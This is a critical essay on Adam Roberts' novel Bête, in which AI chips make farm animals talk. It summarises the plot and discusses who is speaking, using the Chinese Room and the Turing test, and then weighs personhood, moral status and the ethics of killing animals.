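# Adam Roberts' novel Bête: speaking animals, AI chips and who is talking

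## The story and the world of the novel

*Bête* is a science fiction novel by the British writer Adam Roberts, published by Gollancz in London in September 2014. It is set in a near-future England where animal-rights activists have put artificial-intelligence chips into the heads of farm animals, which have started to talk. The narrator, Graham Penhaligon, is a farmer and butcher who loses his livelihood to them and insists, for much of the book, that the chip is talking, not the cow. Animals with chips are called *bêtes* (French for "beasts") or "canny", and those without are called "dumb". Nobody in the novel explains the French word, but Paul Kincaid, reviewing the book in Vector (2015), suspected a pun on the English word "bet", since the plot amounts to a huge gamble about consciousness and the human future.

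Roberts is a novelist, a critic and a professor of nineteenth-century literature at Royal Holloway, University of London. *Roberts, Adam*, his entry in the SF Encyclopedia, lists more than twenty novels since *Salt* in 2000, as well as a history of science fiction and parodies such as *The Soddit*. He rarely writes sequels, and each book tends to explore one strange premise thoroughly. *Bête* came two years after *Jack Glass*, a crime story set in space that won the BSFA Award and the John W. Campbell Memorial Award.

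### The cow and the bolt-gun

The book begins with Graham, a dairy farmer who has trained to butcher his own livestock, raising a bolt-gun to a cow's head. The cow asks, "Won't you at least Turing-test me, Graham?" Megan Leigh, who quotes the line in Pop-Verse's *Bête* (2016), reread it several times because it conveys so much at once. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950 as a way to judge a machine by whether its conversation can pass for a human's. The cow is asking to take a test meant for computers, and has more or less started it by asking.

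The cow argues well, telling Graham that the European Supreme Court is about to rule on animals like itself. Andy Sawyer recounts in Strange Horizons that it also quotes Morrissey, the singer of the Smiths, citing "Meat Is Murder" to support the idea that farming need not involve killing. Ladefoged (2020), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bête*, quotes the cow's theory of consciousness. The cow explains that there is nothing magical about being conscious, and that any brain will manage it, functionally speaking, if it can learn and recall and if its wiring runs in layered loops, with signals converging on a node and then fanning back out to where they started. "Grass, yum," Graham answers. "Moo moo." The cow says it remembers what it was like before the chip, and that its "upgrade" came with complete files on the organisation responsible.

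The cow begs and calls him by his first name, which he lets almost nobody do, but he still fires. Niall Alexander, in Reactor's *Eternal Treblinka of the Spotless Soul* (2014), partly blames the Morrissey lyric and adds that within weeks the same act would have been murder.

The dead cow can illustrate four terms needed to discuss the book. *Uplift* is science fiction's term for raising an animal's intelligence by technology. Moreno Redondo (2020), in *Animal Representation in Recent Anglophone Science Fiction*, explains it as giving the animal the capacity to speak and reason like a human. The activists have uplifted this cow. *Sentience* requires much less. It is the capacity to have experiences such as pain or pleasure, which an ordinary cow presumably has without a chip. To have *moral status* is to count morally for one's own sake. If the cow has it, Graham's shot can wrong the cow itself,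 even though he owns the cow and so damages nobody else's property. *Personhood* is the legal or moral standing of a being that holds rights as people do. A cow could be sentient and have some moral status but still fall well short of personhood, which is why the verdict the cow is waiting for matters so much to it.

### How the chips work

The chips come from a "Deep Green" group. Deighton (2015), in the *Interzone* review *Bête by Adam Roberts*, quotes the novel's description of activists "creeping around farms in the dead of night" and injecting chips into animals' skulls. The activists expected people to treat a talking animal more as they treat each other, and Gollancz's summary of the book describes the injections as an attempt to change animals' legal status. Graham thinks the aim was to stop people eating meat. He also notes sourly that the wider animal rights movement cared about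 "the fluffy ones", such as kittens and baby seals, and not the mosquito. His friend Preacherman thinks the activists could have got away with it if they had stopped at grazing animals, but that giving speech to predators "was asking for trouble".

Activists start the spread of chips among animals, but the chips can then spread without them. Reviewers give different but compatible accounts of how a chip gets into an animal. Nick Hubble, in the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Bête by Adam Roberts*, describes an injection into the cranium. Deighton agrees that the activists inject the chips, but adds that an animal need only swallow one for it to make its way to the brain. Ladefoged quotes a passage near the end of the novel that supports this, in which the narrator remarks that some animals become bêtes by chance, by eating a chip "in the course of feeding".

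Once implanted, the chip grows into the brain tissue, and nobody can remove it without killing the animal. The first bêtes produce plausible stock phrases, mostly animal-rights propaganda, and a listener could fairly take them for recordings. Then the chips, by now full AIs, become more closely integrated with their hosts. Moreno Redondo traces how the animals' talk moves from vegan slogans to opinions and needs of their own, and eventually to plans. Graham attributes the technology to Moore's law, the steady fall in the size and price of computer circuits, which in his view made talking animals inevitable. A cat gives the bêtes' own account of the result: "My consciousness is blended machine and animal brain."

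The chips also connect wirelessly to the internet, so bêtes can read, swap information and recognise a man they have never met. Graham, who has published a piece about shooting the cow, realises one day in front of a group of cattle that all of them have read it and probably think of him as a murderer. It is less clear how closely the link joins their minds. Ladefoged writes of a shared consciousness, while Hubble in the Los Angeles Review of Books speaks only of animals communicating with each other. Communication is enough to explain the scene with the cattle. But a chip also holds its host's memories, and another creature that takes the chip can access them, so the minds of bêtes are less separate from one another than any other minds in the book.

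People do badly with chips in their heads. Graham meets a shambling, incoherent man who seems to know him and who turns out to have one. Deighton reports that a chip always causes schizophrenia when it merges with one of the "higher" animals, while dogs, cows and horses make much better hosts.

### Graham loses the farm

The police interview Graham about the killing, in a scene that Strange Horizons calls macabre comedy. The authorities have to decide whether he has committed a crime, and the cow's head, which contains the chip, has gone missing. Shortly afterwards, the court rules in the animals' favour. The authorities first suspend the killing of canny beasts and then outlaw it, under an Act that calls them "Loquacious Beasts". Graham becomes a minor celebrity as the last person to kill a canny cow legally.

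Bêtes begin competing with people for work, and at almost the same time a synthetic product called Vitameat arrives, leaving little demand for the animals Graham raises and butchers. He gives up the farm. His marriage has already ended, and he gets on poorly with his son and daughter. The narrative then jumps five years, to when Graham is travelling the country as a freelance butcher, killing dumb animals and, illegally, canny ones. He cuts out the canny animals' tongues so that they cannot talk, and tells anyone who asks that the animal had cancer of the tongue.

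Animals now own or lease farms in the countryside he walks through. He passes one that belongs to pigs, and his son Albie works for a herd of cows. When Graham asks the cows how they signed a lease with hooves, they tell him that they are as free to hire a secretary as he is, and that plenty of humans will help because they feel guilty. (He suspects that the cows are making fun of him by drawing out their *m*s.) The press discusses full citizenship for bêtes, partly on the ground that citizens pay tax. Deighton writes that the animals do become citizens, but Ladefoged quotes Graham later recalling that "last year we were thinking of making bêtes citizens", which suggests that the war interrupted the proposal before it was adopted.

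On his rounds Graham stays at a boarding house run by Anne Grigson, who has terminal cancer, and they become lovers. Her canny cat, Cincinnatus, adores her and takes a peculiar interest in Graham. The cat wants him to go to a nearby village and find somebody known as the Lamb. It gives no reason that he will accept, and he refuses on principle: "No talking cat tells me what to do."

Then Anne dies. Graham goes to live in a makeshift tent in Bracknell Forest, west of London, eating whatever he can forage or kill. He starts to think of himself as a wild animal, without romanticizing it. Nature "was never nice", he reflects; niceness is something people built to keep nature out. About a year passes like this.

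### The epidemic, the war and the Lamb

By the time he pays attention to the world again, society is breaking down. A disease, Sclerotic Charagmitis, scars over the mucous membranes of its victims until they die. In *His Beast Yet*, the novelist Christopher Priest gives its everyday name as Sclera and puts the deaths in the millions. Leigh's one complaint in Pop-Verse is that Roberts never explains how the disease arose or how it spreads, even though it becomes a bargaining chip in peace talks. She finished the book unsure whether the animals or their human friends had made it or were bluffing.

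People leave the countryside and crowd into the larger towns, where food and jobs are short. The government turns repressive and shuts down the wireless network, too late to do much good. In the north the army burns bêtes on pyres, and the bêtes raid and kill in return, using tactics copied from human armies. Preacherman repeats a grim joke that soldiers suffer less trauma from this war than from others because the burning enemy smells like a barbecue. Graham hears about most of the fighting second-hand, but a deer bites through his Achilles tendon and leaves him lame. Rats then attack him and film themselves doing it, and a dog tears out a friend's throat.

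Graham meets the Lamb only after a long delay. The Lamb, which leads the bêtes of the south, is in fact a very old ewe, or an AI in the brain of one. The animals are not all on the same side in this war, and the Lamb does not want people to "tar all the bêtes with the same brush". It makes Graham, the notorious cow-killer, an offer under which he would help people come to terms with "the right tribes". *Adam Roberts* (thrak, 2015), a reader's review on the site Worlds Without End, describes Graham's trek across a war-torn England to try to broker the peace.

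Graham's own motive seems more private. Cincinnatus has let him know that its chip holds its memories of Anne, and that he could have them. At this point he tells the cat, "You can call me Graham." To get the memories, he would have to kill the cat and remove the chip, and he would then have the chip in him, with all its effects on humans.

The military first locks him up in Reading Gaol on suspicion of helping the animals sabotage closed computer systems. After his release, he decides to take the chip. By then he has also decided that, if he must betray either his country or his friend, he will betray his country. The fighting leaves the land divided, with the bêtes holding the countryside and the humans packed into cities that can barely feed them.

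Roberts plants a clue to the ending in the narration. According to thrak, Graham the narrator swears less than Graham the character and sees his own faults more clearly, and growing older would not explain so large a difference. In the short last part, Graham lies dead on a table, and the narrator turns out to be a mind on a chip, part Graham and part the animals that have carried it. That mind has now passed to a young vixen.

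## Who is speaking: the animal, the chip or both

The mind that ends up in the vixen has already been in a cat and a man. This is hard to reconcile with Graham's view in the first chapter that a talking cow is a cow with a machine talking inside it. Clegg (2016), in *Bete (SF)*, asks whether the intelligence belongs to the chip, to the animal "or neither". Graham starts out close to "neither", because he thinks the words come from the chip and there is nobody in it.

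### Graham's argument

Laid out in steps, his position runs like this:

1. Cows without chips do not talk.
2. When a cow with a chip talks, the chip supplies the words.
3. So the chip is doing the pleading, and the cow is not.
4. The chip is only a program with a stock of phrases.
5. So nobody is pleading.

Everyone in the story can agree that a cow needs a chip to talk, but the cow could still be the one talking. Stephen Hawking needed a speech synthesiser to talk for the last three decades of his life, and people still understood that he was the one giving his lectures.

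Graham is more convincing when he says that the chip supplies the words. A cow could not have learned Morrissey lyrics or the phrase "axonal projections" in a field. Another cow, which Ladefoged quotes on the limits of what anyone can know, is reciting a sentence from Schopenhauer's *The World as Will and Representation* when it speaks of the world "in which we are and which is in us". But Graham also recites all the time. His narration is full of song lyrics and science fiction, and when he borrows E. M. Forster's line about betraying his country, nobody concludes that Forster is speaking. People get nearly all their words from somewhere else, and the words become theirs when they use them to say something they mean.

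So the step from "the chip supplies the words" to "the chip is doing the pleading" is where the trouble starts. To plead is to want something and ask for it, and it therefore matters who stands to lose if Graham fires. The cow's body certainly does. The chip may not, since a chip can outlast its host, as the cat's chip later does. Something that can move to a new skull has less reason to beg than the cow has. (Unless the bolt goes through the chip, of course, or unless the program just produces begging whenever somebody raises a bolt-gun, which is roughly what Graham thinks.)

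The idea of a stock of phrases comes from a passage, quoted in Strange Horizons, that describes a bête as "a series of algorithms with a database of authentic-sounding phrases and responses". This fits the earliest bêtes, with their slogans, but fits the later ones badly, because stored replies can't cover a long conversation. If Graham might say any of a hundred things at each turn, ten turns allow 100^10, or 10^20, different conversations, too many for anyone to store a sensible reply to each. The cows that tease him about their lease must be composing their answers. Graham could still say that the chip is just a program, whatever kind it is, but he would then need a reason to think that no program could be somebody.

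Graham's friend Preacherman blames the devil. In a speech that Ladefoged quotes, he agrees with Graham that the machine does the talking, and claims that the software is using the animals as "cat's-paws". He considers the unchipped animals innocent and thinks the chipped ones should be killed. He therefore accepts Graham's argument up to the claim that the chip is pleading, but concludes that the chip is a wicked somebody, which the cows' behaviour doesn't rule out.

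### Three answers

The three main candidates for the speaker are the chip alone, the animal speaking through the chip, and a new being that forms when the two merge. Roberts includes some good lines in support of each.

Megan Leigh argues in Pop-Verse that the chips are "really doing the talking", and praises the novel for pointing this out. The early slogans support this view, as does the cow's request for a Turing test, which seems more natural for a computer than for an animal. thrak notices that the bêtes' concerns resemble those people imagine animals have or, later on, those of the AI in their heads, as one would expect if the animal contributed little.

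A minor character quoted by Deighton makes the clearest case for the animal, saying that animals have always had feelings and thoughts and "only now have they been able to bring them out". Priest leans the same way, writing that an "animalistic point of view" arrives with the words. The best evidence is the first cow's remark that it remembers what it was like before the chip. No chip was there to record anything then, so the memory, if genuine, came from the cow's own brain. The remark alone cannot show that the memory is genuine, because a program could produce the same sentence from other people's writing. Asking the cow about an unrecorded event in the cowshed from before the chip would have helped more than a Turing test.

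A deeper problem with the phrase "bring them out" is that it suggests the cow already had the thoughts and lacked only the English. Moreno Redondo cites Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we would not understand it, and the science writer Stephen Budiansky's variation, that a lion that could talk would no longer have a lion's mind. If Budiansky is right, a chip that lets a cow put its thoughts into English also changes what the cow thinks, and the speaker is something that did not exist before the chip was implanted.

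The cat Cincinnatus describes its consciousness as a blend of machine and animal brain. Thrak agrees, and takes the bêtes to be artificial intelligence that has fused with animal intelligence into something new. The way the chips work also suggests this, since a bête's talk changes as the chip grows into its brain, and a chip that suits a cow harms a human. If the chip did all the talking, it should hardly matter whose brain it was in. This isn't conclusive, because a brain could affect how well the chip works without contributing to what it says, but it is better evidence than anything the bêtes say about themselves.

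Cincinnatus has an argument for taking its word. It tells Graham that it knows what it feels in the same way that he knows what he feels, and asks how he can be sure his own feelings are genuine, since he cannot stand outside himself to check. This is a fair reply to Graham's certainty but weak evidence about the cat, because a program full of human conversation would say the same thing whether or not it felt anything.

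In a passage that Ladefoged quotes from well into the first part, Graham thinks over what Cincinnatus has told him and allows that bêtes have conscious minds, though not very advanced ones. Much of the cat's talk was computer, he reflects, "but maybe some of it was echt cat" (*echt* is German for "genuine"). He has begun to wonder how much of the speech comes from the chip and how much from the animal, rather than which of the two is speaking. This counts against Deighton's claim that Graham never believes the animals are really expressing themselves.

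### The Chinese Room and the cow

Graham has no reason for thinking that no program could be anybody, but the philosopher John Searle offers a famous one. Critics of *Bête* mostly turn to other philosophers, Ladefoged to Thomas Nagel and Moreno Redondo to Wittgenstein. The comparison with Searle that follows comes from outside the criticism and is not evidence of what Roberts had in mind, but it helps to show what Graham would have to prove.

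In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching symbols across the batches and choosing which symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, they call the batches a script, a story and a set of questions. They call the symbols he hands back "answers" and the English rules a "program". With good enough rules, his answers look just like those of a native speaker, yet he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Since he is doing everything that a computer does when it runs the program, Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

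Anthony Freeman's *Views into the Chinese Room* (Times Higher Education, 2003) summarises Searle's argument. Programs consist of formal rules (syntax), minds have meaningful content (semantics), and syntax is not enough to produce semantics, so programs are not minds. Critics mostly dispute the claim that syntax is not enough. By 1997 Searle could count more than a hundred published attacks. Freeman says that Stevan Harnad, who edited the journal that published Searle's original paper, was unimpressed by it and meant to refute it, but found the arguments against Searle so bad that he spent his time defending him.

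One of the main objections, the *systems reply*, is that Searle in his room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the baskets of symbols, and that the whole system may understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and could answer questions in a field, but he still would not understand a word of Chinese.

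An early bête is in almost exactly the same position as Searle's man who memorises the rules. The whole program is in the animal's head, and fluent English comes out of its mouth while the animal, if Graham is right, understands nothing. But Searle's answer is questionable, because something in the cow may understand English even if the cow does not. Searle's critics have made the same point about the man, who might have a second mind running alongside his own that understands Chinese without his knowing about it. Preacherman holds a similar but more theological view of bêtes.

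Katherine Hayles extends the systems reply in the National Humanities Center's *Distributing/Disturbing the Chinese Room*. She draws on the philosopher Andy Clark, who holds that the tools a person thinks with can be part of that person's mind. On this view the room knows Chinese, at least as far as its behaviour goes, but Hayles acknowledges that "know" then no longer implies self-aware consciousness. She is willing to count the rule book, the basket and even the slot in the door as thinking in a minimal sense. By that standard, the cow and its chip easily count as one merged speaker. But Graham needs to know whether that speaker minds being shot, and the standard gives no reason to think it does. It is also hard to see where the speaker would end, because bêtes share a wireless network. If a door slot counts, the network surely does too, along with every other bête on it.

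Another objection, the *robot reply*, is that the program may fail to understand because it has no contact with the things its symbols stand for. If the computer were put in a robot, with a camera for eyes and motors for limbs, its word for "grass" would connect with grass. Searle thinks that anyone who makes this reply has conceded his main point, that shuffling symbols is not enough for understanding. He adds that the robot still would not understand. If he and his room were inside the robot, the camera would only send him more symbols. He would follow his rules and hand out other symbols, without knowing that the first set came from a camera or that the second moved the robot's legs.

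A chipped cow is a better case than the robot because it has a living body and a brain that dealt with grass, hunger and fright for years before it had words for them. Searle's answer to the robot reply works against the cow only if its senses reach the chip as more uninterpreted symbols and the cow's own understanding plays no part in what is said. That might be true on the chip's first day, but it is much less plausible once the chip has grown into the cow's tissue.

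Searle would be little help to Graham. He thought that brains produce minds through their biology, and in the same 1980 paper he says it is natural to credit apes and dogs with mental states, because their behaviour makes sense on that assumption and because they are made of much the same stuff as people. He would have no reason to treat the cow differently. If his argument works, it shows that the chip understands nothing merely by running its program. To conclude that "nobody is pleading", Graham also has to show that the cow's brain has no part in what the cow's mouth says. That depends on how the chip is connected to the brain, which Searle's thought experiment cannot settle.

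The first cow's theory of consciousness supports the cow's claim to be conscious better than the chip's, which is odd because the chip is probably the one explaining it. The theory requires memory and layered loops of nerve fibres. An ordinary cow already has both, while a chip has no nerve fibres. Hayles mentions several scientific models in which loops of this general kind let simple, mindless parts add up to a mind, so the theory is not nonsense. Taken literally, the speech gives Graham grounds for thinking that the animal was conscious before anyone tampered with it, but leaves the chip's consciousness in doubt.

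### What a Turing test would show

In Turing's version of the test, a questioner exchanges written messages with hidden partners and tries to identify the machine. Graham would have to put the cow and a person in two other rooms, type questions to both and try to pick out the person. If he picked the cow, he would know that something at the other end can converse like a human, but not whether it was the chip, the chip and the brain together, or something sending the chip its words over the wireless link. All three would produce the same transcript, so he could not use it to tell which one was speaking.

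Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of the test with language models in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Their judges, a mix of undergraduates and paid online participants, chatted by text with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a young, rather introverted character who knew internet slang, the judges chose it as the human 73% of the time. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time with the same kind of instructions, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time. Without a character to play, both newer models were chosen less than half the time. A short set of instructions could hardly have given GPT-4.5 a mind, so the judges were probably detecting something closer to a manner of speaking.

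The cow would also have to lie to pass a strict Turing test, by talking as if it had hands and a childhood. A pig in the novel tells Graham that bêtes have not acquired "that human skill – the ability to lie". If the pig is right, no bête should be able to pass such a test. But in Moreno Redondo's account the bêtes can pass, which is partly why societies write new rules. So either the pig is lying or the test in the novel is looser than Turing's.

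Failing the test would show even less, since a cow that can't speak would fail at once and can presumably feel pain anyway. Passing a long and searching test would count against the crude idea, which Graham relies on, that the chip has only a stock of phrases. But the cow's own theory is about how a brain works on the inside, so it should have asked for a brain scan instead of a test based only on what it says. Freeman reports a similar distinction from the philosopher Georges Rey, who agrees that the Chinese Room defeats the Turing test but thinks this matters only to people who define intelligence by outward behaviour.

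### Who tells the story

The last part of the book raises the question of who is speaking about the narrator, Graham. If he takes Cincinnatus's chip, he stands to gain Anne as her cat knew her, which is not the same as Anne herself or even his own memories of her. Hubble points out that Graham also gives up being a single, unified human subject. The chip then collects him as it collected the cat.

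If the chip alone speaks, a machine has been narrating since the first page, convincingly imitating an angry farmer. This reading has some support, because the chip is the only thing physically present in the cat, Graham and the fox. It would also be ironic, since Graham's own argument would then imply that nobody is telling his story. But the chip was not in Graham's head when he shot the cow or lost the farm. It can only have learned how those things felt from his brain, so even if the chip is the speaker, much of what the narrator says came from a living host.

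The idea that the animal speaks through the chip does not explain the narration well, because the animal with the chip is the vixen, and she never met Anne or owned a bolt-gun. Graham could also be speaking through the chip after his death, but the narrator does not talk like someone who thinks he is Graham. In the passage Ladefoged quotes, the narrator looks at the body on the table and says it no longer has a name, because names belong to the living.

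The narrator's account of its new host is the strongest evidence for a merged being. The narrator says it was selected to become a bête, then corrects itself: "Except that I am not yet. She is still vixen." The chip and the vixen both already exist at this point, so "I am not yet" would be false if "I" meant either of them alone. It makes sense if "I" means what the two will become once the chip has grown in. Bauer (2021), in *Four Legs in the Evening*, calls the narrator "postanimal", a hybrid of technology, human and nonhuman, and refers to it as "her". Roberts also prepares for this merger with a riddle. Hubble quotes a scene in which Graham, locked up in Reading, tells himself a story where the Sphinx warns Oedipus that "the day will come when you become me, and walk on four legs".

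None of this settles who was pleading in the barn. The narrator has been through years of merging, but the first cow's chip may have been new. The chip alone could have produced the early slogans, while a merged being spoke through the later bêtes. Roberts never says when any such change happened.

The ending does change how the barn scene reads, because it shows that the narrator reporting the cow's words is itself a bête. Early on, when the cow sarcastically calls Graham "Mister Penhaligon", the narrator comments that we will have to assume, for the moment, that cows are capable of sarcasm. Ladefoged takes this as a sign that Graham is unreliable, since he hears sarcasm in an animal he believes incapable of it. On a second reading, the comment comes from a narrator that has been a cat and is about to be a fox, and so presumably knows whether animals can be sarcastic.

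## Personhood, moral status and the wrong of killing

The courts in *Bête* have to rule on talking animals before anybody has established who is talking. The cow in the barn expects the European Supreme Court to recognise it as a "conscious, sentient, intelligent being", a phrase quoted in Strange Horizons. The court does so within weeks, and the change in the law soon affects much more than the slaughter of animals.

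### What the law grants

Reviewers agree that the ruling ends the legal killing of bêtes, but they differ over what else it gives them. Moreno Redondo mentions only the ban on killing, while Hubble writes that the animals get the same rights as people. Hubble probably overstates this, since newspapers later in the book are still debating full citizenship for bêtes. But bêtes must have more than protection from killing, because a herd that leases a farm and hires a secretary has to be able to hold property, make contracts and employ people.

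Moreno Redondo attributes the new rules to the animals' rationality and their ability to pass the Turing test. The Act itself protects "Loquacious Beasts", a term that refers to their speech, whereas the court's phrase describes their minds. Lawmakers have an obvious reason to prefer the Act's term, because a farmer can tell whether a cow is talking but not, for certain, whether it is conscious. But "sentient" already describes an ordinary cow, as does "conscious" on most views, so the chip plausibly adds only intelligence, and speech is the evidence for that.

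The police question Graham about the dead cow before the law changes, and they don't have the cow's head. The head contains the chip, which makes it the best evidence that the shooting had an unusual victim. Graham escapes a murder charge because he shot the cow before the new law, but canny cows themselves don't change between his shot and the verdict. If the court is right that they are conscious, intelligent beings, this cow was already one when he shot it.

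The cows say they have as much right to a secretary as Graham has, and they are legally correct. Like a cow, a company has no hands, and people sign its leases for it. But a company also feels nothing, and nobody wrongs the company itself by closing it down. We can therefore conclude very little about whether it is wrong to shoot cows from their power to sign a lease.

Citizenship doesn't settle that either. Ladefoged regards the newspapers' plan to tax bêtes as a new way to exploit them, while Moreno Redondo thinks the bêtes want to work and pay taxes because they see an advantage in adapting to human conventions, as domesticated animals have always done. When Graham remarks that people are now burning the animals they nearly made citizens, Cincinnatus, the cat, asks whether citizenship is an "infallible protection" against shooting, bombing and gas. Ladefoged concludes that citizenship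 might leave bêtes worse off than they were before they could talk, because citizens also get killed in wars. That seems wrong, since farmers raised most of these animals for slaughter. Still, the cat is right that a legal right to life makes killing a crime but doesn't always prevent it.

### Speech as the test

A law that protects talking animals gives butchers a reason to silence them. When Graham removes a canny animal's tongue, he leaves its chip and brain intact. If speech made the animal a person, removing its tongue would turn it into livestock, and he could then kill it without doing wrong. Nobody would accept this reasoning about a man who had lost his tongue. Speech is therefore at most evidence that an animal is a person, and an animal that cannot speak may still be one.

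Protecting bêtes is awkward for the law because many cows have never spoken. Ladefoged points out that nobody would think of an ordinary cow as "dumb" without a talking one to compare it with, and argues that protecting bêtes further lowers the status of other cows. Dumb cows have lost no legal rights, but they now rank below some members of their own species. Moreno Redondo reports that bêtes look down on dumb animals and call humans "brutes". She expects bêtes to side with whoever shares their abilities, whatever the species, and fears that they may end up mistreating everyone else.

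In their 2024 chapter on the novel, Liza Bauer and Nora Castle criticize the use of language as the criterion for personhood. According to *Animals and Science Fiction*, Boothby's (2025) review of the collection that includes the chapter, they argue that uplift embodies human exceptionalism, the belief that humans stand apart from and above other animals. With this belief comes the idea that language separates persons from the voiceless, whom people may then treat as "killable". On this argument, giving a cow speech saves that cow but keeps the rule that animals without speech may be killed.

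"Killable" is a term from the theorist Donna Haraway. Bauer, in *Livestock and Literature*, explains that Haraway thinks it "a misstep to pretend to live outside killing", because all eating involves some killing. Haraway would therefore replace "thou shalt not kill" with "thou shalt not make killable", meaning that people should answer for each death and treat no species as disposable. Bauer adds that scholars in critical animal studies doubt this, understandably, since a cow may not care whether its killer has thought about it responsibly. But Haraway's principle does show what is wrong with the Loquacious Beasts rule, under which nobody has to answer for killing a cow that cannot speak.

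The rule has some justification, however. Killing an animal can hurt it, and it takes away whatever good life the animal had left. It may also defeat the animal's wish to go on living, and if the animal has asked to be spared, the killer overrides that refusal too. A cow that can't speak can still suffer and lose its future, but it cannot refuse in words, and it is hard to say whether it has any wishes about the future. These differences may be a good reason to treat killing a talking cow as worse, but they don't justify treating it as murder while treating the killing of other cows as routine work.

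Graham makes a similar point more rudely. He assumes his readers eat meat and tells them, "You don't object to the killing as such. You object to my manner." A reader who eats beef can fairly reply that this cow said no, but that does little to justify killing the cows they eat, which had no chance to refuse.

Animals could also have a political voice without speaking English. Moreno Redondo draws on *Zoopolis* (2011), in which the political theorists Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that domesticated animals should be citizens, with human mediators to work out what they need and prefer. A cow that always heads for the same gate is already telling a patient mediator something about its preferences. Mediators can get things wrong, but replacing them with a chip may not solve the problem. If the chip supplies some of the opinions along with the words, it is also a mediator, and its work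 is hard to check.

### Whom the bolt-gun wrongs

The argument so far has switched between the cow and the chip. It is clearer to ask separately whether each is sentient. The table lists the victims of Graham's shot in each case, assuming at first that the shot destroys the chip.

| | The chip is sentient | The chip is not sentient |
|---|---|---|
| The cow is sentient | The shot wrongs both. If the chip survives, only the cow dies, but the chip loses its body and its voice. | The shot wrongs the cow alone. Whether the chip survives makes no difference. |
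| The cow is not sentient | The shot wrongs the chip alone. If the chip survives, nobody dies, but the chip loses its body and its voice. | The shot wrongs nobody, whether or not the chip survives. |

Graham probably belongs in the top right. He thinks the chip is only a program, but after a life of dairy farming he has almost certainly noticed that cows feel pain. If so, the talking cow has the same claim on him as every silent cow he has killed. Even if his argument that nobody is pleading works, it shows only that the pleading doesn't make the killing worse. The killing may still be wrong because the cow feels pain.

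The law is also hard to justify in that square, because it protects only one of two cows that are alike in every way that matters. It is easiest to justify in the bottom left, where cows feel nothing and the chip is somebody. Anyone who believes this must agree with René Descartes, who, as Bauer recalls, reduced animals to automata without feeling, and must also believe that a computer can be more than that.

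If a sentient chip survives its host's death, the wrong done to it is closer to eviction than to killing. How bad that is depends on whether a chip without a host experiences anything. In the first cow's case, nobody can examine the chip because the head has disappeared.

The question returns when Graham kills Cincinnatus. Physically, he does much the same to the cat as he did to the cow, but the cat has offered him its chip and expects its memories to carry on. Consent and survival both seem to make the killing much less terrible. Yet the cat's own brain, which may have had feelings, dies on the spot, and the offer may have come mostly from the chip, which could survive.

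The table also leaves out the possibility that cow and chip have merged into one mind. The shot would then have a single victim, and saving the chip would save only part of that mind. The narrator at the end of the book has Graham's memories but still describes Graham as dead.

### Deciding without knowing

Nobody in the barn knows which square they are in, so they have to decide how to act without knowing. Andy Sawyer, writing in Strange Horizons, wonders in a brief parenthesis whether believing that bêtes may have something like a soul is a version of Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that reason cannot establish whether God exists, so people should bet that he does, because they gain infinite happiness if they are right and give up little if they are wrong.

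Sawyer doesn't develop the comparison, but it can be put into numbers. Let *p* be the chance that the cow in front of Graham has a person's claim to life, *H* the badness of killing such a being, and *c* the loss from sparing it. Graham should put down the bolt-gun if *p* × *H* is greater than *c*. Suppose he is 95% sure that the cow has no such claim, and thinks killing a person is 10,000 times as bad as losing a carcass. Then *p* × *H* is 0.05 × 10,000*c*, or 500*c*. He would have to be more than 99.99% sure before shooting was the better choice.

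Graham's bet is in some ways easier than Pascal's, because he only has to refrain from shooting the cow, while Pascal's bet requires belief, which is hard to adopt on purpose. Graham can also wait for the verdict that the cow has told him is coming. A court cannot detect consciousness, but it can tell him whether killing the cow would legally be murder. Waiting would cost him a few weeks of feed, whereas he couldn't undo the killing if the court decided it was murder.

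In Gollancz's summary, Graham begins to suspect that he may be about to commit murder and goes ahead, which makes his position worse. A hunter who fires into a moving bush, thinking there is probably a deer in it, has acted badly even if he is right. By that standard, Graham is at fault in all four squares of the table, including the one in which he wrongs nobody.

This kind of reasoning can be hard to limit. Ladefoged mentions that wineglasses in the novel remind people to drink less, and a manufacturer could easily make one that begged not to go in the dishwasher. If even a tiny chance of a mind were enough, the glass would need protecting too. There has to be some evidence beyond the begging. The canny cow's living brain provides it, but every other cow has a living brain too. The evidence that an ordinary cow can suffer is much better than the evidence that a chip can, so anyone who spares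 the canny cow on these grounds ought to feel uneasy about killing the rest of the herd.

Sparing an animal may also put human lives at risk, beyond the loss of its meat. Preacherman worries about talking predators, and by the time of the war bêtes are killing people. Pascal faced a similar problem with rival gods, since a bet on one might offend another. The wager gives Graham a strong case for sparing a cow in a barn, but it gives much less guidance to a soldier facing an armed and organised herd, because lives are at risk whether or not the soldier shoots.

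### Speciesism and bacon

Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. The novel contains a blunt exchange about it, which Niall Alexander prints in Reactor. In a passage that Alexander credits to the writer Charles Patterson, humans have been at war with other creatures since the first hunter picked up a spear. They run farms and laboratories like slave camps, make animals do tricks and kill them for sport. Speciesism, the passage concludes, is "more deeply entrenched within us even than sexism". (Deighton lists that line among Graham's own thoughts, but Graham's reply begins with "Bollocks", so Alexander's version seems more likely.)

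Graham answers that sexism is complicated because men want to reduce women's complex lives to something simple and turn women into instruments for their own desires. He sees nothing complicated about speciesism, which he says "is just another way of saying I like the taste of bacon."

It's a good joke with a sensible point. A man who eats bacon needn't despise pigs or have any theory about them, whereas sexism has produced a huge number of theories about women. But Patterson's claim was about how deeply speciesism is rooted, and a simple habit can be very hard to change. Graham has also described his own trade without noticing, since turning another creature into an instrument for one's desires is a fair summary of pig farming.

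The retort is a weaker defence of eating meat than others Graham could have used. A farmer can appeal to his livelihood or to people's need for food. If he appeals only to taste, he is weighing a pig's whole life against a breakfast. Taste also cannot explain most of Patterson's examples, because nobody eats laboratory animals for their flavour. It cannot explain why, as Graham himself complains, the animal rights movement preferred kittens to mosquitoes.

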